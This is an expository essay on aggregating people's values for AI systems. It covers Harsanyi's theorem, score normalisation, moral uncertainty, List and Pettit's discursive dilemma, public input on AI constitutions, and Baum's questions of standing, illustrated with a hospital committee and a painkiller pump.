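*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that shows where the addition comes from. The example here replaces the paper's fruit with medical treatment for two patients, Anna and Ben. Both would most like a full course of treatment and least like nothing. Anna could also get tablets, which are as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of the full course, and Ben could get an injection, which is as good for him as a 50 per cent chance. The collective scale is set at zero when both get nothing.

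Two different coin tosses could decide who gets treated. In the first, heads gives Anna the tablets and Ben the injection, and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives Anna the tablets and Ben nothing, and tails gives Ben the injection and Anna nothing. Each patient has the same chance of the same treatment in both tosses, so by the unanimity condition the tosses are equally good. The first is worth half the value of treating both patients. The second is worth half the value of treating Anna alone plus half the value of treating Ben alone. So the value of treating both must equal the sum of the values of treating each alone.

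Anna is indifferent between the tablets and a 60 per cent chance of the full course. If Ben gets nothing either way, the collective value of giving Anna the tablets is therefore 0.6 times that of giving her the full course. If giving the full course has a collective value of w₁ for Anna and w₂ for Ben, treating both patients is worth 0.6w₁ + 0.5w₂, which is Harsanyi's formula.

People who care about equality may reject the step with the coins, because the first toss treats both patients or neither, while the second always treats only one. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to doubt the unanimity condition. In 1967 Peter Diamond questioned whether the collective ranking should obey expected utility theory. If giving the last dose to Anna and giving it to Ben are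 equally good, the theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Anna, but the hospital's supporters of a lottery think the toss is better.

The conclusion still partly applies to a committee that only roughly accepts the conditions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that when the unanimity condition nearly holds, the collective ranking is close to a weighted sum.

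The proof also assumes that Anna's outcome and Ben's can vary separately. This fails when members judge a rule for the whole hospital, because the hospital cannot adopt A for the doctor and C for the nurse. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that a version of the theorem holds without this assumption, but it is harder to prove and may not determine a single set of weights.

### What the theorem leaves open

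Even where the collective ranking fixes the weights, the theorem doesn't determine what that ranking should be. A hospital that gives Anna's utility a hundred times the weight of Ben's still satisfies all three conditions. Doubling Ben's utility numbers and halving his weight leaves the collective ranking unchanged, so calling two weights equal is meaningless until the hospital has a common unit of utility. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), the weights are indeterminate because many choices of unit are valid, and several well-known rules with separate justifications differ only in the unit they implicitly choose.

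*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) proposes a way to determine unique weights from people's preferences over lotteries alone. But these preferences cannot show how much something matters to one person compared with how much it matters to another. Two nurses may accept exactly the same gambles between A, B and C even if one cares passionately about the choice of rule and the other hardly cares.

In Harsanyi's theorem, the uᵢ represent what he called subjective preferences, and W represents one person's ethical, or impartial, preferences. He did not intend the theorem for combining different people's moral judgements. The doctor and the nurse could both accept it but choose different weights for the same patients, leaving the hospital with two versions of W to combine. The hospital could apply the theorem again, with both versions as inputs, but the new weights would set how much each member's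 conscience counts, and facts about the patients' welfare could not determine those weights.

In the best-known criticism of Harsanyi, Sen and later the economist John Weymark objected that his utilities need not measure well-being, so their sum need not be what utilitarians want to maximise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a case in which a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their utilities sum to about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other none, the sum is about 3.2. Maximising total utility therefore favours the equal division, although total well-being is the same in both. This result is prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, and it meets all of Harsanyi's conditions.

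The same square root describes a cautious person, who would rather have five units for certain than toss a coin for ten or nothing. Harsanyi's theorem therefore links a society's attitude to inequality to its members' attitude to risk. Utilitarianism follows only if we also assume that a gamble is as good for a person as the average well-being it offers, which many people would find implausible when the stakes are high.

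Harsanyi could not see what Sen was asking for. In a reply that Greaves quotes, he called Sen's refusal to describe these utilities as welfare an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory, "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity, so there was no exact scale for his utilities to misrepresent. On her view, he gave a vague term a reasonable meaning, and the dispute is about words. John Broome and Mathias Risse offered another defence. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that their defence had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not accept that it settled the matter.

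For a committee, the objection is practical. If the hospital infers strength of opinion from choices between gambles, a cautious nurse will give her middle option a higher score than a bold nurse who has the same opinion of all three rules. Because she dislikes risk, she would do more to help a compromise win. Greaves may be right that nobody can say exactly how much fairer one rule is than another, but the hospital can still object to a measure that mixes opinions about fairness with attitudes to risk.

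### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem applies only when the probabilities are objective or agreed, as *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out. Suppose a hospital must combine the views of a doctor, who thinks the chance of an epidemic this winter is 90 per cent, and a nurse, who thinks it is 10 per cent. When a choice matters only to the doctor, the unanimity condition requires the hospital to rank the prospects as she does, so it must use her 90 per cent, and for the same reason it must use the nurse's 10 per cent when a choice matters only to him. The hospital cannot use both figures in one expected-utility calculation, so it must give either the doctor or the nurse no weight.

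The unanimity condition then looks less attractive. Suppose a new rota would be worth +2 to the doctor and −3 to the nurse if there is an epidemic, and −3 to the doctor and +2 to the nurse if there isn't. The doctor thinks the chance of an epidemic is 90% and the nurse thinks it is 10%, so each expects to gain 1.5. Both vote for the rota, but if their units are comparable, it produces a total loss of 1 whether or not there is an epidemic.

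Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes but their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference. This suggests that the hospital should first estimate the epidemic from the evidence, then ask its staff only how good each outcome would be. The advice is harder to follow with moral judgements, because if they are beliefs that can be true or false, as the epistemic view of voting holds, it isn't obvious that they deserve more deference than a forecast.

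### Putting everyone on the same scale

A hospital that cannot directly compare the units its members use can require them all to use the same scale. Suppose it adds a fourth rule, D, which gives the drug to whoever asked first, and asks 100 people to score all four rules.

| Group | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 people | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 52 people | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal ranges | 48 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
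| Total with equal standard deviations | 111 | 104 | 104 | 0 |

Everyone's scores already run from 0 to 1, so with equal ranges B and C each beat A by 52 to 48. Another method equalises the standard deviation, which measures how widely a person's scores spread around their average. Each of the 48 people has an average score of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433, while each of the 52 has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing the same scores by each person's standard deviation gives A 48/0.433, or about 111, and B and C 52/0.5, or 104 each, so A wins.

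The argument for equal ranges is that they give each person the same maximum effect on a contest between two options, while the argument for equal standard deviations is that people should have the same effect over the whole menu. With four options there are six pairs, and people who support only A distinguish between the options in three of them, while people who support B and C do so in four. The second group therefore has more influence overall when ranges are equal. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for this by making everyone's squared differences between options add up to the same amount.

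Both methods violate independence. With equal standard deviations, the winner changes if the hospital removes D, even though everybody gives D a zero. Without D, the two groups' scores have the same standard deviation, and B and C beat A by about 110 to 102. With equal ranges, removing D has no effect, but adding an extreme option can change the winner. Suppose someone proposes rule E, which the 52 think is as far below A as A is below B, and which the 48 think is as bad as B. The 52 people's scores now run from 0 for E to 1 for B and C, with A at 0.5. A's total rises to 74 and B's stays at 52, so adding E makes A the winner even though nobody supports E.

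The hospital could reduce this problem by fixing a long list of rules in advance and using it to set everyone's scale, regardless of which rules are practicable that week. It would then have to choose the list, and a member who understood the arithmetic would want to control that choice to give her own views more weight.

Neither scale measures how strongly people feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for welfare. If everyone's best outcomes count as equally good and their worst as equally bad, a modest person's satisfaction with cheap food counts as much as the satisfaction of someone who is happy only with caviar. In the hospital, a nurse who thinks all the rules nearly equal gets the same range as a patient who thinks one of them monstrous. With only two options, both methods give every voter the same gap between them, which amounts to majority rule and gives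 no extra weight to the 49 people who think A monstrous.

It is therefore more accurate to defend either scale as a fair way to share influence. That defence suits a hospital that wants to settle a dispute among equals, but a hospital that wants to know how much its rule harms people's consciences needs information that rescaling their scores cannot provide.

### Moral theories as voters

One person can face the same problem when she is unsure which moral principle is right. A doctor may think "most years gained" is probably correct but give some credence, or probability of being correct, to other principles. The standard proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. She scores each option under each theory, multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, and picks the option with the highest total. Like Harsanyi's formula, this requires comparable units, and it's unclear what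 would make a unit of wrongness in one theory equal to a unit in another.

In 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed treating the theories as voters, each with a share of the vote equal to the credence in it. For theories that only rank the options, he recommended the Borda count. Suppose the doctor gives 60 per cent credence to a theory that ranks A-B-C and 40 per cent to one that ranks B-C-A. The split matches the committee of five, so the Borda count picks B again, although the theory she thinks more likely to be true favours A. B is the safer choice because neither theory ranks it last.

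MacAskill preferred the Borda count to rules that always pick the Condorcet winner. Under those rules, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a choice that the theory ranks lower. The Borda count avoids this because extra credence in a theory moves all the totals towards that theory's ranking, but it still violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Some theories specify how much better one option is than another, but have no common unit with other theories. For these, MacAskill and others proposed variance normalisation, which applies the equal-standard-deviation method to theories. The earlier table of 100 people can also represent one doctor who is unsure which theory is right. If she has 48 per cent credence in a theory under which only A is acceptable and 52 per cent in one under which B and C are acceptable, the method selects A.

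Normalising is attractive partly because it limits the influence of extreme theories. Suppose a doctor is 99 per cent confident in a theory that scores a treatment at +10 and gives 1 per cent credence to one that scores it at −1,000, while both score doing nothing at 0. The expected choiceworthiness of the treatment is 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so the theory she almost entirely rejects determines the result. Critics call this fanaticism. If she gives both theories the same variance across these two options, the first outweighs the second by 99 to 1. But the scores then no longer reflect how catastrophic the treatment is under the second theory, unless she sets the scale across many decisions, so that a theory can count for more in some than in others.

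Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should also vary with the situation. They treat a credence as a stand-in for the share of a population that supports a theory, so their method also combines people's views. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, starts with a credence of 0.6. A two-level version, in which the robot follows a rule where one exists and calculates consequences otherwise, starts with 0.4.

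| Theory | Score, left room | Adjusted credence, left | Score, right room | Adjusted credence, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot is too small to predict consequences well, so Szabo and Modgil cut the credence in any score that depends on predictions to a tenth. They then rescale the credences to add up to one. Three of the four scores depend on predictions. The fourth, the two-level theory's score for the right-hand room, comes from a rule about saving lives. The robot goes to the right-hand room, although the left-hand room ranks higher under both theories.

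This violates unanimity, and Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can violate it. They don't consider this a serious fault, and compare it to Simpson's paradox. The University of California at Berkeley once admitted a higher proportion of men than of women overall, even though women had the higher admission rate in four of its six largest departments. Women applied more often to the departments that were hardest to enter. In the robot's case, the left room's average depends mostly on the theory that gives low scores, and the right room's mostly on the theory that gives high ones.

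The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the robot's choice. If we add 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, the left room keeps the same lead under that theory, but it now wins overall by 4 to 3. With fixed credences, adding a constant to one theory's scores never changes the result. Adjusting credences separately for each action therefore requires comparable levels as well as comparable units, and Szabo and Modgil give no reason to think that one theory's zero matches another's. It would also be more natural to treat a bad forecast as uncertainty about the facts, since the robot's doubt about its blockade prediction is not by itself a reason to doubt that consequences matter. Szabo and Modgil do make a good case that surveying people about their principles in the abstract is a poor guide to how much each principle should count in a fire.

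### Values that people refuse to trade

All these methods assume that enough of one consideration can outweigh any other. But people hold some values sacred, meaning that they refuse to trade them for any amount of ordinary goods. A patient may believe that the hospital must never sell a dose to the highest bidder, whatever it could do with the money.

Her view conflicts with continuity, the axiom that gives every outcome a finite utility. Suppose she thinks a new scanner is better than the present arrangements, and the present arrangements are better than a sale. Continuity implies that some gamble between the scanner and a sale is as good as the present arrangements. If she would refuse any such gamble, however small the chance of a sale, no set of finite utilities can represent her opinion. Harsanyi called the continuity postulate "almost trivial", which is probably true for choices between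 ordinary goods.

The hospital could still assign a number to the badness of a sale. If it chooses 1,000 units, selling will have the better total as soon as 1,001 people would each gain one unit. The patient will say that the hospital has misunderstood her. With a larger number, the same disagreement would arise once more people stood to gain.

Giving the patient's objection an infinite weight is worse, because almost any policy carries some tiny chance of a corrupt sale. Her objection would outweigh every other consideration, and policies would be compared only by how likely they made a sale. If a second member held with equal firmness that the hospital must never turn away a dying patient, and only a sale could pay for the beds, the total would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The patient may also refuse to trade because she thinks lives and money are not comparable at all,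 rather than because she places an enormous value on one of them. In that case, her ranking is incomplete and expected utility theory does not apply to it.

Normalising her scores doesn't help her either. If a sale is on the ballot and she scores it 0, she may have to score A at 0.99 and B at 1, which leaves her almost no say between them, though she may also care a great deal about that choice. The hospital could restore her full range by removing the sale from the ballot before anyone scores the other rules. It would then need a test for which refusals justify removing an option, because a member who merely dislikes lotteries could veto them by calling them unthinkable.

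## Voting on principles and voting on verdicts

Rankings and scores record people's conclusions but not their reasons, and a group often needs to agree on reasons too. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of a promotions committee that has to judge whether a candidate is qualified and experienced as well as whether to promote her, and whose answers must be consistent. The need to agree on reasons is more pressing with a machine, because it will face cases that nobody voted on and can handle them only by extending some principle.

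### Three judges and a pump

Suppose a hospital lets patients control their painkillers with a bedside pump, and a machine can lock the pump. Three judges, a doctor, a nurse and a chaplain, all accept the principle that the machine should intervene if and only if the harm is serious and the patient has not consented to the risk. One night a patient keeps raising her dose.

| Judge | The harm is serious | She has not consented | The machine should intervene |
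|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Chaplain | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The nurse thinks the patient accepted the risk when she signed a form. The chaplain thinks that she was too drowsy to agree to anything, but that she is in little danger. Each of them reasons correctly from the shared principle, yet the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

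The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this pattern in courts, where judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant breached it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. List and Pettit call it the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that reasons together. It arises when the majorities for the premises overlap too little. If 65 of 100 judges accept each premise, as few as 30 may accept both.

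### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem also arises under voting rules other than majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. In the pump case, P is "the harm is serious", Q is "she has not consented", and "intervene" amounts to "P and Q".

Each person's judgements must be complete (she accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she accepts). No aggregation rule can guarantee collective judgements with the same three properties while meeting these conditions:

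- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of such judgements.
- Anonymity: exchanging two people's judgements never changes the result.
- Systematicity: if exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither, and a given pattern of support has the same effect in every profile.

Anonymity and systematicity imply that whether the rule accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges support it. In the pump case, "serious harm", "no consent" and "do not intervene" each have two supporters, so the rule must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "intervene", which implies the two premises it rejected.

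The argument extends to any larger panel with an odd number of judges. We add judges in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, which keeps support for the three propositions equal. With an even number, half the judges can favour intervention while half oppose it, and the rule must then accept both "intervene" and "do not intervene" or neither. Requiring a two-thirds vote does not avoid the problem, because the proof does not depend on the larger number winning.

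This theorem concerns yes-or-no judgements on logically connected propositions, whereas Arrow's theorem concerns rankings of options. The two are related. If we treat "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" as propositions, a majority cycle is also a set of majority judgements that cannot all be true.

Arrow's conditions and List and Pettit's differ more than the problems do. List and Pettit's anonymity condition rules out giving a chair two votes, which Arrow would allow because he bans only a dictator. Their systematicity condition also assumes that all propositions are treated equally, which Arrow's independence condition does not. They accept that systematicity is the most controversial of their conditions, and it does look odd in the pump case, where two of the propositions are the reasons for the third.

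### Ways out of the dilemma

Most practical solutions give up systematicity.

| Procedure | Serious harm | No consent | Intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on the conclusion only | No collective view | No collective view | No |
| Vote on intervention, then harm, then consent | Yes | No | No |
| Vote on intervention, then consent, then harm | No | Yes | No |
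| Find the nearest consistent set | Tie | Tie | Tie |

If the panel votes only on the premises and deduces the decision from the results, the machine locks the pump. The hospital can give a reason for this, but only the doctor agrees with the decision. With more premises, the procedure can reach a decision that every voter opposes. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each premise has a two-to-one majority.

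If the panel votes only on the conclusion, the machine leaves the pump alone. Two of the three judges agree with this outcome, but they have no common reason to give the patient's family. If the family asks whether the danger was slight or whether the consent was valid, a majority of the judges would say no to each question. The verdict also gives the machine very little guidance for the next patient, who may be in more danger or may have signed a clearer form.

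On the epistemic view of voting, the choice between these procedures depends partly on which mistake is worse. Suppose each judge has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each premise, and all their errors are independent. When both premises are true, voting on the premises is right 61 per cent of the time and voting on the conclusion 49 per cent. When only one premise is true, and the machine should not lock the pump, voting on the premises is right 83 per cent of the time and voting on the conclusion 89 per cent. Voting on the premises therefore misses fewer patients who need help but locks more pumps needlessly.

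A larger panel would increase the difference. When intervention is right, each judge has only a 49 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of accepting both premises and so favouring it. As the panel grows, a majority for intervention becomes less likely, even though the judges are fairly reliable about each premise.

A third procedure takes the propositions in a fixed order and lets each result bind the later ones, so the outcome again depends on the order. If the panel starts with the premises, the machine intervenes. If it starts by rejecting intervention and then agrees that the harm is serious, it must conclude that the patient consented, although two of the three judges think she didn't. If it takes consent second instead, it must conclude that the harm is slight, which two of the three also deny.

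List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which propositions should come first. The nurse may treat the consent form as a premise, while someone else may be so sure that locking an adult's pump is wrong that she starts from that verdict and reasons back to the premises. The order may also depend on when each question happens to come up. In their example, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then asks in September whether it should cut spending on everything else.

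The remaining procedure in the table selects the consistent set of judgements that requires the fewest changes to the judges' answers. The doctor's set contradicts the nurse on two propositions and the chaplain on two, so it requires four changes. The nurse's set and the chaplain's set also require four each, and rejecting both premises requires five, so the three judges' sets tie.

Weighting the propositions breaks the tie, but the outcome then depends on the weights. If disagreement about intervention counts for more than disagreement about a premise, the nurse's and the chaplain's sets win and the pump stays unlocked. If it counts for less, the doctor's set wins. In a larger panel containing only these three kinds of judge, the unweighted method adopts the view of the largest group. With three judges like the doctor, two like the nurse and two like the chaplain, it would lock the pump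 although four of the seven judges oppose it.

The panel could instead keep systematicity and require a very large majority for every judgement. If there are k propositions and more than (k − 1)/k of the judges must accept each one, at least one judge accepts everything the group accepts, so the result is consistent. For three propositions the threshold is more than two thirds, so a panel of three must be unanimous. The doctor, the nurse and the chaplain would then have no collective view on anything. List and Pettit warn that such a group usually could not act. For a machine, failing to act also has consequences, because the pump stays unlocked.

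The dilemma also disappears if an odd number of judges can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The median judge then agrees with the majority on everything. This condition resembles Black's single-peaked condition, and discussion might bring it about. The pump panel can't be lined up this way. The doctor is alone in her view on intervention, so she would have to be at one end, but then whether the nurse or the chaplain was in the middle, that person would disagree with both of the others on one of the premises.

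### Asking the public for principles

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write and vote on principles for a language model. The two organisations used Constitutional AI, which trains a model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe what was, to their knowledge, the first language model trained on principles from such a process.

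The 1,002 participants were American adults, representative of the population by age, gender, income and region, except that the organisers screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

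Huang and colleagues did not simply count approvals. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement s then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s),

which is the estimated chance that a random member of one group g agrees, multiplied by the same chance for the other group. A statement that 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one accept scores 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. In practice the cut-off was 0.723, so this statement would have failed with about 86 per cent support overall.

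*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of rule by the majority.

That description is partly right, since principles that most participants favoured then govern the rest. But a statement could pass only if at least 72.3 per cent of each group accepted it, which protected the smaller group more than an ordinary majority vote would have.

As a practical cut-off, Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. They merged duplicates by hand, because an idea that appeared more often might have influenced the model more. They then reworded each statement as an instruction. For example, a demand for respect became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

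Nobody voted on the finished text. Participants cast about 38 votes each, far fewer than the number of statements, and perhaps no one would have accepted the whole list. At least one person would have been guaranteed to accept all 95 ideas only if each idea had the support of more than 94 in 95 voters, or about 99 per cent. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), 51 people compared two whole machine-generated constitutions, and 50 others judged six individual principles each.

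About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two performed almost equally on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

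More surprisingly, the public model's answers on a test of political opinions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans than the other model's, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality. If so, people had voted for principles that made the model answer less like them. This is not necessarily a failure, since someone can hold firm political views and still want a machine to keep out of politics.

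The experiment did not directly measure how well the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) still described a model's adherence to specific principles as an open question. The lower bias is therefore evidence that changing the text changed the model, but not that the model followed each principle.

### Asking the public for verdicts

OpenAI took the opposite route when it sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Roughly a third were in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of five to twenty prompts on contentious subjects and explained the rankings, but did not vote on the document itself.

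OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read the document, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead of from the text.

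OpenAI tried two methods of turning verdicts into principles. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the document, and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how much participants would value a response that recognised an indirect sign of suicidal intent. However, the researcher could not have read the answers of a much larger public.

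Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and practical constraints in an internal review. *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, lists a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic or politician. It also reports that many participants favoured allowing political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI declined to do, and that a large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed. The public's verdicts were therefore advisory.

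This is close to voting on conclusions and working out the premises afterwards. It has the same weakness as the hospital's vote on a single dose, because several principles can fit the same verdicts. The written reasons help narrow down the principles, but OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It also concedes that deciding whether comments on particular conversations support a general rule is inexact.

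*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later project, used more of what the same participants had said. It collected their ratings of criteria for a good response to each prompt, from −10 (the model should avoid this) to +10 (the model should do this). Participants could also write their own criteria. After cleaning, the data contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, many of which conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid religious commentary unless asked, and another was that it should include the relevant Islamic context.

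Hitzig and colleagues released the full set of criteria and a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Building the shorter version resembles searching for a nearest consistent set, except that it keeps the most popular criteria that fit together instead of minimising disagreement. They tested both versions with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. People preferred the response that the criteria scored higher a little over 60 per cent of the time, and the two versions did about equally well.

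Removing the contradictions therefore did little to reduce accuracy in predicting what people preferred, at least for the 140 prompts in the test. But it removed minority opinions, and Hitzig and colleagues say the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They offered the result as a tool for studying disagreement and model behaviour, not as a new rulebook.

### Drafting a statement for the group

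A group can also vote on complete statements. In the 2024 "Habermas Machine" experiment, a language model drafted statements for a group and ranked them by predicting which ones the members would prefer. Such a draft can contain a compromise that a list of yes-or-no questions leaves out. For example, a draft might propose that the pump wake a nurse whenever consent is in doubt. The doctor, the nurse and the chaplain could all accept this without agreeing on either premise.

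Choosing among the drafts still requires an aggregation rule. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers used language models to write consensus statements and tested a range of social welfare functions, which are formulas for combining people's preferences. The choice of formula can change the winner, as it did when the hospital's members scored their three rules. A statement may also be popular because it is vague. All three judges might approve "the machine should respect patients and keep them safe", which doesn't settle whether to lock the pump.

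### When approved principles conflict

Principles that win approval separately can conflict in a given case. One principle in the public constitution was that the model should avoid letting people come to harm through inaction, and another was that it should avoid giving information without high confidence that it was correct. Suppose a father far from any doctor asks how much medicine to give a feverish child, and the model is only fairly sure of the dose. The first principle favours answering and the second favours holding back. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and wrote that resolving them in practice would need much more human input.

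A fixed order of priority is one way to resolve conflicts between principles. In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, as the blogger thezvi describes it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, platform rules come first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and then default guidelines. This order settles conflicts between levels but helps less when two principles at the same level conflict. A strict order also lets a minor consideration at a higher level override a serious one below it.

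Even a complete order would leave the machine to decide when a principle applies. The doctor, the nurse and the chaplain agreed on their principle and its wording, and disagreed only about whether the harm was serious and the consent valid. OpenAI had the same problem with a guideline that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Different readers could take it to support different rankings of the same responses. Whoever trains the machine to interpret such words has some of the power the vote was supposed to give the public.

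*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined to record lasting disagreement. A machine could then treat a contested principle more cautiously, but it would still have to do something about the pump. The hospital could also send difficult cases back to the panel and ask which principle should give way. That would combine votes on principles with votes on verdicts, but somebody would have to choose the cases. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback it received.

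## Whose judgements count and how they are measured

Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers who want a machine to follow society's ethical views must first settle standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). They must make these decisions themselves because the process cannot run without them. For example, before OpenAI asked the public to rank responses, its staff decided whom to ask and what to show them. Even a hospital that let its staff vote on whether patients should have a vote would already have given the staff the first say. Similarly, women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

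Baum identifies three reasons for using society's views. The procedural reason is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so a few programmers should not impose their ethics on everyone else. The abstention reason is that designers who would rather not deal with ethical questions can leave them to society. The wise-crowd reason is that many people together tend to find better answers than one person does.

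The abstention reason fails because designers who hand the question to other people still have to choose those people. The procedural and wise-crowd reasons conflict. Anyone who says that a crowd finds better answers needs a standard of "better", and it can't be the crowd's own combined view, because every crowd would meet that standard. The standard has to come from an ethical view that somebody chose beforehand, which the procedural reason was supposed to rule out. Baum slightly overstates this conflict, since a person can believe that right answers exist and that crowds tend to find them without knowing what the answers are. But that person can't test whether crowds do tend to find them, which was the hospital's difficulty with the jury theorem.

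### Who has standing

A designer can give standing to one person by building in his own favourite theory, or to a machine's users, perhaps without noticing, by letting the machine learn from them. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. The passengers benefit from speed, while everyone else gets the pollution. In one study he cites, energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on the car's programming. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, and a small group who talked to it a great deal taught it vulgarities that many other people did not want.

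Counting everyone's judgements means including people who would train a car to drive dangerously. A designer who wants to exclude them has to specify who they are. Ideas about madness and mental illness have changed greatly, so today's list of unfit people may come to look as bad as earlier lists.

Elections usually exclude children, but about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Baum thinks the exclusion may do little harm as long as parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. This argument is less convincing for children's judgements than for their interests. Young people are generally more accepting of gay and transgender people than their elders, so a robot that enforces good behaviour in public would learn different standards if it left out young people's judgements.

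Future generations have nobody close to them to speak for them. Research typically finds that people value future events less than present ones, so a machine that learns only from the living will probably give little weight to people who come later. Those people could vastly outnumber the people alive now, so ignoring them is a serious matter, but counting each of them equally would leave the living with almost no say.

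Robots already manage livestock in some places. Baum argues that if these robots learn their values from people alone, they could continue the present treatment of farm animals, or make it worse by replacing a farmhand's empathy with a manager's callousness. If the animals also had standing, the robots might find gentler methods or, in the extreme case, conclude that they should set the animals free.

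A cow can suffer, and its behaviour shows some of what it wants, but it presumably has no ethical judgements about matters such as how to divide feed fairly. The same is true of infants, and people who do not exist yet have no opinions that anyone can observe. Giving any of them standing therefore means appointing a human proxy, and the machine then records the proxy's opinion about their welfare. A designer might do just as well to put animal welfare directly into the machine's goals. Baum accepts that in such cases it may hardly matter whether the machine consults society or follows a theory its designer chose in advance.

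AI systems raise a different problem. A sufficiently advanced one might form ethical judgements and state them clearly, but anyone with enough hardware could copy it. If a hospital with 100 staff gave every copy a vote, 101 copies could outvote the entire staff. The hospital could instead give each program one vote, regardless of the number of copies, but it would then treat two identical machines differently from two people who agree. An owner could also evade the rule by making each copy slightly different. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Baum cites, would avoid the problem by never building machines that merit standing. That might mean giving up some of the most capable ones.

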